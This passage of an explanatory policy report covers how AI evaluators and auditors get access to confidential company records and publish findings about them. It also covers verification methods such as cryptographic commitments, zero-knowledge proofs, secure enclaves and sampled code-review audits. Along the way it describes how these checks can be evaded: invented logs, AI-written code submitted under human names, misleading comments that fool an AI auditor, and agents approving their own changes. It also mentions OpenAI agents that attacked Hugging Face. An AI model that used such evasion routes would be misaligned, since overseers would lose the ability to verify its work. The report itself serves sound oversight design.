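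The ruling also benefits oversight, because a company that trusts the promise of secrecy may hand over its log voluntarily, and much of the government's access to AI models depends on voluntary cooperation. But making it easier for companies to confide in an agency also makes it harder for the public to find out what the agency did with the information.

Two limits remain on what an agency can withhold under the exemption. Since 2016, it has been able to withhold a record only if it foresees that release would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if another law forbids release. Judges disagree about what this requires after Argus Leader, and some still ask for evidence that disclosure would hurt the company commercially. The information must also be commercial. In July 2025 the federal appeals court for the western states ruled that reports on the race and sex of federal contractors'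 staff were not. A journalist could argue by analogy that a count of safety staff or skipped reviews is not commercial either, because it describes how a company is run rather than what it sells.

The trusted-partner messages raise a different question under the exemption. The government says it derived the names from confidential customer lists, a classic commercial secret, that companies submitted for national security purposes. But the government wrote most or all of these messages, and they record its decisions about who may use a model early, so Protect Democracy can argue that those decisions are not information obtained from a company.

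European law on access to EU documents also protects commercial interests and investigations, but officials must release a document if an overriding public interest requires it. FOIA's Exemption 4 has no such override. Someone requesting the Commission's correspondence with OpenAI could at least argue that the public's need to know about a dangerous model outweighs the company's interest in secrecy, while an American requesting similar records would have to show that the exemption did not apply.

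## What hired evaluators may see and publish

The public rarely learns what a regulator read in a company's confidential files. But an evaluator given access by the company often publishes a report, so outsiders can learn something about evidence they will never see. How much the evaluator can disclose depends on its contract with the company.

### How an evaluation contract works

If the company with the monitoring software hires an evaluator to check its safety practices, the contract has to specify the scope of the work, what the evaluator can access and must keep secret, the company's rights over the draft report, and payment.

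An evaluator hired only to assess how well the monitor detects attacks has no reason to ask who reviewed the code. If the scope includes the review rule, the evaluator still needs access to the log and preferably to the engineers. When METR reviewed a pilot risk report by Anthropic in 2025, the company supplied redacted and unredacted drafts. METR then followed up on the report's arguments and obtained more non-public evidence, in writing and in conversation. Both the report and the review were revised several times as a result.

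Evaluators often set their own secrecy rules in addition to those in the non-disclosure agreement. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

The company's rights over the draft matter most to the public. Suppose the evaluator writes, "Engineers skipped the review for 5% of changes, including a change to the alarm threshold of 0.8." A company with a right to comment could point out that the true figure was 4%. With a right to redact trade secrets, it could also remove the threshold. A right to approve the whole report would give it full editorial control, because it could withhold approval until the evaluator wrote that engineers "generally" followed the review rule.

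A broadly worded right to redact can come close to editorial control. Nearly everything an evaluator learns inside a company is non-public, including the 5% figure, which is not much of a trade secret. A clause that lets the company remove any non-public information could therefore cover the main finding, unless the contract exempts conclusions.

An AI company may pay evaluators a fee, let them use its models for free, or give them nothing. METR runs on donations, but AI companies have given it access and tokens, the units in which they measure use of their models.

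### Independence of method, access and publication

When a company calls its evaluator independent, it may mean that the evaluator can choose its own methods, see the evidence it needs, or publish what it finds. An evaluator can have one of these freedoms without the others. If it chose its own methods but could only send queries to the model, it could not check whether the company followed the code-review rule. An evaluator with access to the whole log but no right to publish could report the result only to the company.

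In its early 2026 pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR had deep access but limited freedom to publish. backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* explains that METR tested internal models, read their chains of thought and wrote a private report for each company. METR then needed the companies' approval to include non-public evidence in the public report, but the companies had no editorial control over the rest. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR stated that, except where noted, the redacted information was not important to its conclusions.

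Companies can also influence a report by commenting on it. In August 2026, METR and Redwood Research published an investigation of the OpenAI agents that had attacked Hugging Face. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) recounts that the investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and had access to more than a thousand logs of the agents' actions. OpenAI could remove non-public information. The investigators also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after hearing the company's comments. But they said that, apart from exclusions they identified, they had omitted nothing relevant to their conclusions.

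Those changes may have made the report fairer. But an evaluator that hopes to be invited back has a reason to soften its tone, and readers who see only the final version cannot tell whether the changes made the report fairer or just milder. Evaluators could help by publishing a list of the substantive changes they made at a company's request.

### The dispute of autumn 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access much like an employee's. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) quotes him as saying that they would verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both how it trains its models and the finished products. He compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks.

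Amodei also said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed within days that they should have "editorial independence". In a document published on September 22, OpenAI also acknowledged the need to protect confidential information and intellectual property, according to Radar Digital. Editorial independence can conflict with confidentiality, and neither promise settled who would decide in that case.

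The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) describes a letter from outside experts, backed by the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, that set conditions for embedding evaluators at OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic named Faculty, the AI arm of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator.

On October 13, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Reuters relied on two unnamed people familiar with the talks, who said the companies feared that findings could reveal trade secrets and that embedded staff could take proprietary information to rivals. Another person, who knew of earlier dealings with the companies, said the information needed to judge a model's risk can overlap with what the companies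 regard as crucial intellectual property, which leads to arguments and redactions.

The negotiators discussed two safeguards against leaks. The first was to have company employees watch the embedded team at work. This might stop an evaluator from copying files, but an engineer would be less likely to admit to skipping reviews with a manager in the room. The second was to bar people embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would discourage candour less, but an evaluator could still move to a rival the following month, and few people have the skills for this work. A waiting period between assignments would protect secrets better but make the shortage of evaluators worse.

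Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI still wanted strict control on October 5, but that by October 8 Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on. Anthropic replied that this account did not fit all of its work. It said that evaluators it had worked with before decided their own methods, findings and publications, but that it kept the right to review and approve reports by new firms while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports, and that it usually removed confidential details and let evaluators say publicly when it had made large cuts.

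Anthropic's reply confirms the most important part of the story, because even a temporary right to approve a report is editorial control. A new evaluator may well misunderstand what it sees, but the company could correct mistakes with only a right to comment. It is unclear whether the approval right applied to Faculty.

Reuters also saw contract terms, but summaries of its article contradict each other about them. According to Stan, one contract states that the companies already using it let evaluators publish confidential details without the company's consent. Radar Digital reports that certain contracts already forbid evaluators to disclose confidential information without permission. Radar Digital's version seems more plausible, since it matches the terms METR has disclosed for its own work and few companies would willingly agree to the terms Stan describes. But the summaries might describe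 different contracts, so neither is a reliable source for the industry's standard terms.

Two days after the Reuters report, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access and would publish its results. The company said it could not make everything public because some information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, was commercially sensitive. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and workspace but could still require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

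### What METR could publish about Anthropic

METR published the first results from its deeper access on November 5. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the work. Over eleven weeks, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on computing power, staff numbers and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

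METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a statement about redactions. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, but METR could say whether it had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on what was missing. METR shared its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and noted that some redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing the secrets.

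Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a standard trade secret argument, and probably a good one here, because a record of which uses of AI speed up research would be valuable to a rival. But that record is also the best evidence of how fast research is speeding up, so redacting the parts useful to a rival would have removed that evidence.

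The redactions still kept the public from seeing evidence that might have led other experts to a different conclusion. METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it together. Readers would have lost less if METR had simply counted skipped reviews in a log and the log had been hidden.

Redactions had mattered much less a few months earlier. In its review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) examined five redactions. Anthropic had labelled four of them as protecting intellectual property, and METR thought the label fitted most of these, although one contained only commercially sensitive information. METR judged, with a qualification about one passage, that publishing the material would have had some downside for Anthropic without greatly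 improving the public's understanding of the risk. An evaluator that reads both versions can thus tell readers whether a company's redactions seem justified, which nobody does under California's law.

A hired evaluator can also compare a company's public claims with its private ones. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the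 risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The table compares the terms of these engagements.

| Work | What the evaluator could use | What the company could do to the public report |
|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot at four companies | Internal models, chains of thought, non-public evidence | Approve the non-public evidence in it |
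| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI | More than 1,000 agent logs, six days on site | Remove non-public information |
| METR at Anthropic, August to October | About fifteen interviews, internal data | Remove non-public information |
| Anthropic's new evaluators | Depends on the contract | Review and approve the whole report |

In the middle two rows, the evaluator could at least warn readers about important cuts. Using that right would reveal almost none of a company's trade secrets, and without it readers could not distinguish a complete report from one missing its best evidence.

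### What auditors would examine under *Frontier AI Auditing*

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, proposed a more demanding system in January 2026, months before the dispute. Outside auditors would verify a developer's claims about safety and security, and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft of models or data, and wider social harms such as addiction to AI.

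The auditors would examine the whole company, including how it makes safety decisions and uses models internally. Tests of a finished model cannot show whether managers ignored a warning before launching it, and a model can cause harm even if it is never sold. Auditors would therefore need to interview staff and have access to models, governance records and data on how the company divides its computing power. In the monitoring example, they could check whether engineers followed the review rule, who knew about the skipped reviews, and whether anyone had the authority to stop a launch because of them.

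The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At the first level, which corresponds to the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the second, they see more non-public information, rely less on the company's word and assess risks across the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

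Auditors at the fourth level could rule out any significant deception by the company. They would have to establish, for example, that nobody had edited the review log before handing it over. Neither the third nor the fourth level is feasible yet, partly because the technical methods for checking are immature. Labeling each audit with its level would still help, because a hospital could then see that a first-level audit had not tested whether the company was lying.

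Brundage and colleagues argue that public transparency alone cannot justify trust in the leading developers. They say that many relevant details are rightly confidential and that it takes an expert to interpret them. Outsiders also have good reason to doubt companies that check their own work. The argument holds for details such as the inner workings of a filter, which the public should not see and mostly could not assess. It is weaker for simple facts that any reader can understand, such as whether a promised test took place. Companies should publish those facts even if they are also audited.

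The paper also proposes limiting companies' influence on the auditors. A company could correct factual errors but not unduly pressure the auditors over their conclusions. The company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, would receive the full report, while the public might get a summary or a redacted version. Under such a rule, a regulator could have read the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's November report without other developers learning anything from it.

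Several of the paper's many writers work for organisations that evaluate AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, so they may benefit if audits become routine. But they also want one body to accredit auditors and another, modelled on the US board that oversees accountants, to punish bad auditors.

### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

A company that chooses and pays its evaluator can replace one that is too critical, so the evaluator may go easy on the company without being asked. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture for Faculty's work, and that Anthropic acknowledged when announcing the deal that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic has since said that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is so large that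 the fee is probably a tiny part of its revenue, but its partnership with Anthropic to help companies adopt Claude could be worth far more.

METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, only free tokens that it used mostly to analyse data. Critics still question its independence. SE Gyges points out that METR shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and that METR says some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. SE Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. Curi (2026) notes in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that others have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has long funded work on AI risk.

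METR's record is evidence against the charge that it tells Anthropic what the company wants to hear. METR (2026) concluded in May that the section on automated research in an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support the section's conclusion, partly because Anthropic had relied on a small and poorly framed staff survey. Anthropic later gave METR deeper access. The criticism that METR lacks authority is harder to answer, because even an honest donor-funded evaluator cannot continue its evaluations if it loses access.

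The Federation of American Scientists, a science policy organisation, wants to take the choice of auditor away from developers. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes that Congress create a federal clearinghouse with three main tasks:

1. It would accredit auditors who met minimum standards.
2. It would collect fees from AI companies that opted in, and use them to fund audits.
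3. It would assign an auditor to each audit.

In the monitoring example, the company would pay its fee to the clearinghouse and accept whichever qualified auditor the clearinghouse assigned. An auditor who reported the skipped reviews would have no reason to fear losing the next contract.

Experimental evidence suggests that this kind of arrangement can work. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested one on industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat and published the results in 2013. Some plants kept choosing and paying their own pollution auditors. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common pool and had somebody recheck a sample of their readings. The assigned auditors reported much more truthfully, and the plants then cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does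 not show how much assignment alone achieved. A pollution reading is also easier to recheck than a judgment about whether a model is safe.

A federal clearinghouse might not be neutral, however. The Federation warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies, and cites this as a reason to rely on private auditors under government oversight. But the officials who accredited and assigned those auditors would face the same political pressure, and an administration that wanted to favour one developer could send it a lenient auditor. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, a supposedly independent division of the Commerce Department, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

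Developers could object to showing their secrets to auditors they had not chosen, some of whom might have just left a rival. Letting developers reject auditors with a specific conflict of interest would address much of this objection, as long as they could not keep rejecting auditors until they got one they liked. A more basic weakness is that participation is optional, so the developer with the most to hide could stay out. In a letter to Senate leaders on September 16, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations argued that audits must be mandatory and independent, because voluntary commitments go only as far as companies allow.

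### The auditors promised under the White House accord

On September 29, 2026, leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. According to Anthropic, the signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. That description doesn't specify who chooses the auditor, what it may see or whether it may publish anything. A company could apparently keep the pledge by hiring an auditor that reported only to the company's board.

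On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire. It presented the agreements as a way of keeping its earlier pledge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors and the investigations they will carry out. But he argues that the programme falls short of a stronger promise. On September 12, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised to give embedded evaluators the same access as an employee. OpenAI did not mention that promise when it announced the agreements. Mowshowitz hopes the programme is a first step towards keeping it.

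In October, Radar Digital, citing Reuters, reported that the industry had no widely accepted binding standards for such audits, which left each company and its evaluator to agree on access, secrecy and publication. Unless the accord gives auditors a right to publish, each auditor will have to negotiate that right with the company before auditing it.

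## How to check a claim without publishing the secret

Even an auditor with a firm right to publish has to convince readers who will never see the evidence. Suppose the company in the monitoring example claims that a human who did not write the code reviewed every change to its monitoring software. Some methods of checking this claim let a trusted person see the company's records under supervision, while others let an overseer check a statement about the records without seeing them.

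| Method | What it could establish about the code reviews | What the overseer has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised reading room | Whether the company's records support the claim | That the records are genuine and complete |
| Neutral referee | Whether a blacked-out passage needs protection | The referee's judgment and discretion |
| Signed development records | Which account approved which change | That the right person controlled the account |
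| Cryptographic commitment | That nobody altered the log after a certain date | That the log was accurate on that date |
| Zero-knowledge proof | That every entry names two different people | That the log is accurate and the proof software works |
| Secure hardware | That an agreed program produced the reported result | The chip's maker, and often the cloud provider |

### Reading rooms and redaction referees

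In a supervised reading room, an overseer examines secret records on the company's premises without removing them. The two sides first agree on which records the overseer may open. The overseer reads them on a computer with no internet connection and takes notes, which the company checks for secrets before the overseer takes them away.

How much an overseer learns depends on the rules of the inspection room. Under the terms that Cybergenetics offered Corey Pickett's lawyers, their expert would have had to study 170,000 lines of code while taking only handwritten notes. For the inspection to be useful, the overseer needs to be able to search the files, run the code and question the engineers.

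Casper and colleagues describe a remote alternative in which the developer gives auditors a mock version of its model and data to examine freely while they write their tests. The developer then runs the tests on the real model. This exposes less, but the auditors have to trust that the developer used the right model.

A reading room mainly takes skilled labour. METR's staff, for example, spent eleven weeks on their autumn assessment of Anthropic. But the method works for any kind of record and needs no new technology, and evaluators have already used versions of it at OpenAI and Anthropic.

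A neutral referee could settle disputes over redactions. The company would explain why it wanted to black out a passage, the evaluator would explain why readers needed it, and the referee would read the original and decide. The referee could also order a compromise, such as replacing an exact alarm threshold with a range. Judges do something similar when they read disputed documents in private.

Casper and colleagues suggest that a developer who objects to an auditor's request for access should be able to ask a referee to rule on the objection. The referee would need enough technical knowledge to judge which kinds of access are risky. For example, showing an auditor a small subset of a model's weights probably poses little risk, but some measurements of the model's internal activity could let the auditor reconstruct the weights. A referee costs money, takes time and becomes one more person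 who knows the secret. No leading AI developer appears to have appointed one. METR has commented publicly on Anthropic's redactions, but it is a party to the disputes over them and cannot overrule the company.

### Signed records and cryptographic commitments

An engineer who approves a code change can add a digital signature with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that someone holding the secret key approved exactly that code. Signing takes almost no effort, and many programmers already do it. But an AI agent working on an engineer's computer might be able to use the engineer's key, and one engineer could hold two keys.

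The company also issues the keys, so it could invent a code review and sign it. For the same reason, *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) rejects signed receipts as proof of which AI model wrote a reply, calling a receipt "a statement by the party whose cheating we want to detect".

A cryptographic commitment stops the company from changing its records later without being detected. The company runs its log through a hash function, a standard calculation that turns any file into a short fingerprint. Changing a single letter produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files that share one. The company publishes the fingerprint and keeps the log private. An auditor who is later shown the log can recalculate the fingerprint and check that it matches the published one.

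The company can also commit to a log in a way that lets it reveal one entry at a time. It adds random characters to each entry, so that nobody can check a guess at the contents, and then computes the entry's fingerprint. It combines the fingerprints in pairs and repeats this with the results until one is left. To prove that an entry belongs to a log of 10,000, the company can reveal that entry and about 14 fingerprints.

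The company has to commit to its records before it learns which entries the auditor will check, or it could alter only those. *OVIG* (2026), a proposal for checking how a company trained a model, follows this order. It also requires the company to keep the underlying evidence, since the auditor can't check a fingerprint against a file that no longer exists.

Commitments are quick to compute even for AI models. In a comparison using Llama 2 7B, a small open model, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that committing to the full record of the model's calculations took 5.8 milliseconds, while a zero-knowledge proof took 388 seconds. However, the faster method reveals whichever parts the checker opens, including some of the model's weights.

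### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing the data. For example, the company could prove that all 10,000 entries in its log have different ID codes for the author and the reviewer. Software would turn this statement into a large set of equations that hold only if the statement is true. It would then encode the hidden values so that any error spreads through most of the encoding, and answer checks of the encoding at a few random points. A false statement would almost certainly fail these checks, and random masking would keep the answers from revealing the hidden values.

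Most such research on AI concerns a different claim, that a particular model produced a particular reply. An evaluator could use such a proof to confirm that customers are getting the model it tested. In November 2026, Anthropic released a prototype, FlashProve. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, explains that the provider publishes a fingerprint of its model's weights and attaches to each reply a proof that those weights produced it. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could also help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development.

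Anthropic tested FlashProve on Meta's open model Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters, rather than on Claude. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that committing to the weights, which a company has to do only once per model, took about 39 minutes. One H100 chip then produced proofs for about 110 tokens (short pieces of text) a second. Checking the proof for a 1,024-token request took about 17 seconds without any AI chips.

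Proofs have become much faster to produce. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that took about 2,646 seconds per token for Llama 2 7B. Constantin reports that the only earlier proof for Llama 4 Maverick took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens; at FlashProve's speed, the same number of tokens would take about nine seconds.

FlashProve still uses 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, so hardly any company would pay to prove every reply. If an auditor chose one reply in 1,000 at random after the company had sent it, the proofs would add less than 10% to the cost of running the model.

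FlashProve is still a prototype, and Pogorelec reports that Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the formal proofs and the running code all describe exactly the same system. Song objects that FlashProve proves the calculations of a whole-number version of the model, while companies run their models with decimal approximations. The two versions can give different replies, and an honest company could not then prove the reply its model gave. Song's alternative checks randomly chosen parts of the calculation that the company actually ran, but under the method's default settings a company could skip almost half of the calculation and still pass.

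Longer conversations may also take more computation to prove. *Sable* (2026), which presents a rival system that does not yet hide the weights, notes that FlashProve works with 1,024 tokens at a time. At that length, relating pieces of text to one another is a small share of the model's work, but that share grows as the text gets longer.

Proofs about training are further from practical use. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), the tested steps took 130.6 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters and a 512-token sample. Developers train their leading models on trillions of tokens.

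### Secure hardware that runs an agreed test

A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer that encrypts its memory, so that even the computer's owner cannot read it. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip, and the chip uses this key to sign a fingerprint of the software it is running. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, used an enclave to test a model without showing the developer the questions or the evaluator the weights. Their method has five steps:

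1. One side starts an enclave on a rented server.
2. Both sides check the signed fingerprint to confirm that the enclave is running the software they agreed on.
3. The developer uploads its model and the evaluator uploads its questions, both encrypted.
4. Each side reviews and approves the code that the other wants to run.
5. The enclave runs the test, releases the agreed result and shuts down.

The code in the fourth step may itself contain trade secrets. Trask and colleagues would let each side black out parts of its code if software first checks that the hidden parts use only basic operations from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

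The pilot tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on unpublished questions about dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. MLCommons, which makes AI benchmarks, supplied the questions, and staff from AVERI, an institute that studies AI auditing, assessed the answers. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own questions. Trask and colleagues believe nobody had previously used an enclave to protect both a company's frontier-class model and another organisation's private test.

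They put the extra computing at less than 5%, citing an article by the chipmaker Nvidia, and found that legal agreements and code review were the main obstacles. A year earlier, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) reported in *Attestable Audits* that testing the small open model Llama 3.1 8B cost 21.7 times the normal GPU cost. Their enclave had to run on ordinary processors because the Amazon technology they used did not support GPUs.

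An enclave should keep its contents secret unless the cloud provider and the chipmaker work together to break it. In the pilot, however, Google owned the model, ran the cloud service and helped verify the enclave's signature. Some of Google's code also remained hidden without passing the approved-list check. AVERI knew this and accepted it, but an evaluator who suspected Google of cheating would have wanted a different cloud provider. Song adds that enclaves depend on the chipmaker's keys and built-in software, and that some specialised AI chips, including Google's own, lack this protection.

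Some questions about code require judgment and are hard to express as an equation, such as whether the monitor sends every serious alarm to a human. In *Agentic Witnessing* (2026), an AI auditor inside an enclave reads private code, answers the overseer's questions and signs a record of the session. Brundage and colleagues similarly suggest AI-written summaries of material too sensitive to share. The AI auditor could make mistakes, though, and a company could try to fool it with misleading comments in the code. One version of the system also sends some of the material to an outside AI provider, which would then see part of the secret.

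### Checking 300 of 10,000 code changes

The company could combine a commitment with a reading room to support its claim about code reviews:

1. The company lists the 10,000 changes it made to the monitoring software in a year. Each entry contains a fingerprint of the change, the time of approval, and codes in place of the author's and reviewer's names.
2. It publishes a fingerprint of the whole log.
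3. The auditor draws 300 entries at random, using a method that neither side can rig.
4. On the company's premises, the auditor compares those entries with the original records and checks that the codes stand for two different human employees.
5. The auditor publishes the result.

Suppose the auditor draws 300 changes at random and finds that all of them were properly reviewed. If 1% of all changes had lacked a proper review, each draw would have had a 99% chance of picking a properly reviewed one, and the chance of this happening 300 times in a row would have been 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. A higher failure rate would make that result even less likely, so the auditor can rule out rates of 1% or more at 95% confidence. A quick way to estimate this limit is to divide three by the size of a sample with no failures, which here gives 3/300, or 1%.

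The exact limit at this level of confidence is slightly lower, at 97 of the 10,000 changes, because the auditor never draws the same entry twice. If more than 97 changes had lacked a proper review, the sample would come back clean less than 5% of the time. This does not mean that there is a 95% chance that the company is telling the truth.

The published result could read:

> The company committed to a log of 10,000 changes before the auditor drew a random sample of 300. According to the company's records, a human other than the recorded author approved each of the 300 changes before release. At 95% confidence, fewer than 1% of the logged changes lacked such an approval. The auditor did not test whether the log was complete or how carefully reviewers read the code.

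This statement reveals no names, code or alarm thresholds. It is also weaker than the company's claim that a human reviewed *every* change. To lower the limit to 0.1%, the auditor would have to check about 2,600 entries. At 20 minutes each, the work would grow from 100 hours to almost 870. A single failure in the original sample of 300 would disprove the company's claim and raise the limit to about 1.6%.

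A random sample is also likely to miss a rare but dangerous change. If one unreviewed change switched off the alarms, a sample of 300 would have only a 3% chance of including it. So the auditor should also check every change to the most sensitive parts of the monitor and every change engineers made during an outage.

### What a clean sample can miss

The auditor can sample only the changes in the log. If engineers made another 200 changes in emergencies and the company left them out, no sample would include them. To look for missing changes, the auditor could pick lines from the live monitor and check whether they appear in the log. A better check would be to rebuild the monitor from the logged changes and compare its fingerprint with that of the live program. A mismatch would show that something was missing. But this would not catch a change that engineers later reversed, or an alarm threshold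 that they stored outside the code.

In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose devices that fingerprint all data entering and leaving a whole data centre through its cables. An auditor could later demand any of that data for inspection, making it harder for a company to hide work by omitting it from its records. They estimate that a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

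The log's authorship labels also come from the company. Suppose engineer 9 asks an AI model for a change, gets engineer 14 to submit it, and then approves it. The log would show a human author and an independent human reviewer, although an AI wrote the code and the reviewer requested it. The auditor could compare the log with usage records from the company's coding tools, but the company holds those records too, and they wouldn't include an engineer's use of a private account.

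A named reviewer may not have read the code. If someone approved 900 new lines after 40 seconds, the auditor should be suspicious, though a slow approval may only mean that the reviewer was away. With the company's permission, the auditor could insert harmless faults into proposed changes and count how many the reviewers caught. This would test the reviews directly, but staff who knew about the test might read more carefully than usual.

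Better cryptography would not solve these problems. If a company invented all 10,000 entries, it could still give a valid zero-knowledge proof that each entry named two different people, and a secure enclave would still count the invented reviews correctly.

### What interviews, whistleblowers and penalties could add

Interviews are probably the best way to find out whether reviewers read the code. The auditor could pick a change from the sample and ask its reviewer, with no manager present, what the change did and what could have gone wrong. A reviewer may forget one change from months ago, but someone who cannot explain any of ten recent changes probably did not read them.

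Employees can also help find missing entries. The company could let each engineer see the entries under their own code, so that someone who made an emergency change would notice if its entry was missing. That person would need to be able to report the gap safely, for example under the protections that California's SB 53 gives some whistleblowers.

Whistleblowers are most useful against large-scale fraud, because a company that invents thousands of reviews usually needs several people to help or keep quiet. This protection may weaken as AI agents take over more of the record-keeping, since fewer people would see the fraud.

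Penalties for false statements give a company a reason to be honest about things an auditor cannot easily check, such as whether the log is complete. The published fingerprint would strengthen these penalties because the company could not later replace a false log with a better one. But a penalty deters lying only to the extent that the company expects to be caught. If it thinks it has a 10% chance of a $1 million fine, the expected cost of lying is only $100,000.

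Personal liability might work better. An American executive who wilfully certifies a false financial report can go to prison for up to 20 years, and a legislature could require executives to certify, under a similar penalty, that a safety log is complete. This would do little to prevent careless reviews, since an executive may sincerely believe that the reviewers read the code.

### How inspectors of medicines and nuclear plants protect secrets

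Kwon and Casper note that drug companies in the United States must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) their trial plans and results before and during testing. FDA inspectors can also examine manufacturing records, but not prices or financial data. A federal official who unlawfully reveals a trade secret learned at work can go to prison for up to a year. When the FDA publishes its reasons for approving a drug, it blacks out manufacturing secrets.

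The International Atomic Energy Agency also limits what its nuclear inspectors see. Many countries have signed an agreement that lets them arrange "managed access" to protect commercial secrets, for example by covering equipment, as long as inspectors can still do their checks. At a uranium enrichment plant, inspectors can measure the material going in and out and take samples without learning how the centrifuges work.

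These inspectors have advantages that AI overseers lack. Uranium has weight and leaves physical traces, while a company can copy or change a model without leaving any sign outside its own systems. Drug regulators can refuse to approve a medicine until they get the evidence, so the company has a strong reason to hand it over. They also inspect factories against established manufacturing standards, but there is no agreed standard for how carefully a human must read code changes written by an AI.

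AI systems also change faster than most factories. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, and propose that findings lapse automatically when their assumptions no longer hold. The hospital would learn little about the monitor from a clean sample of last year's code reviews if the company had since let AI agents approve their own changes.
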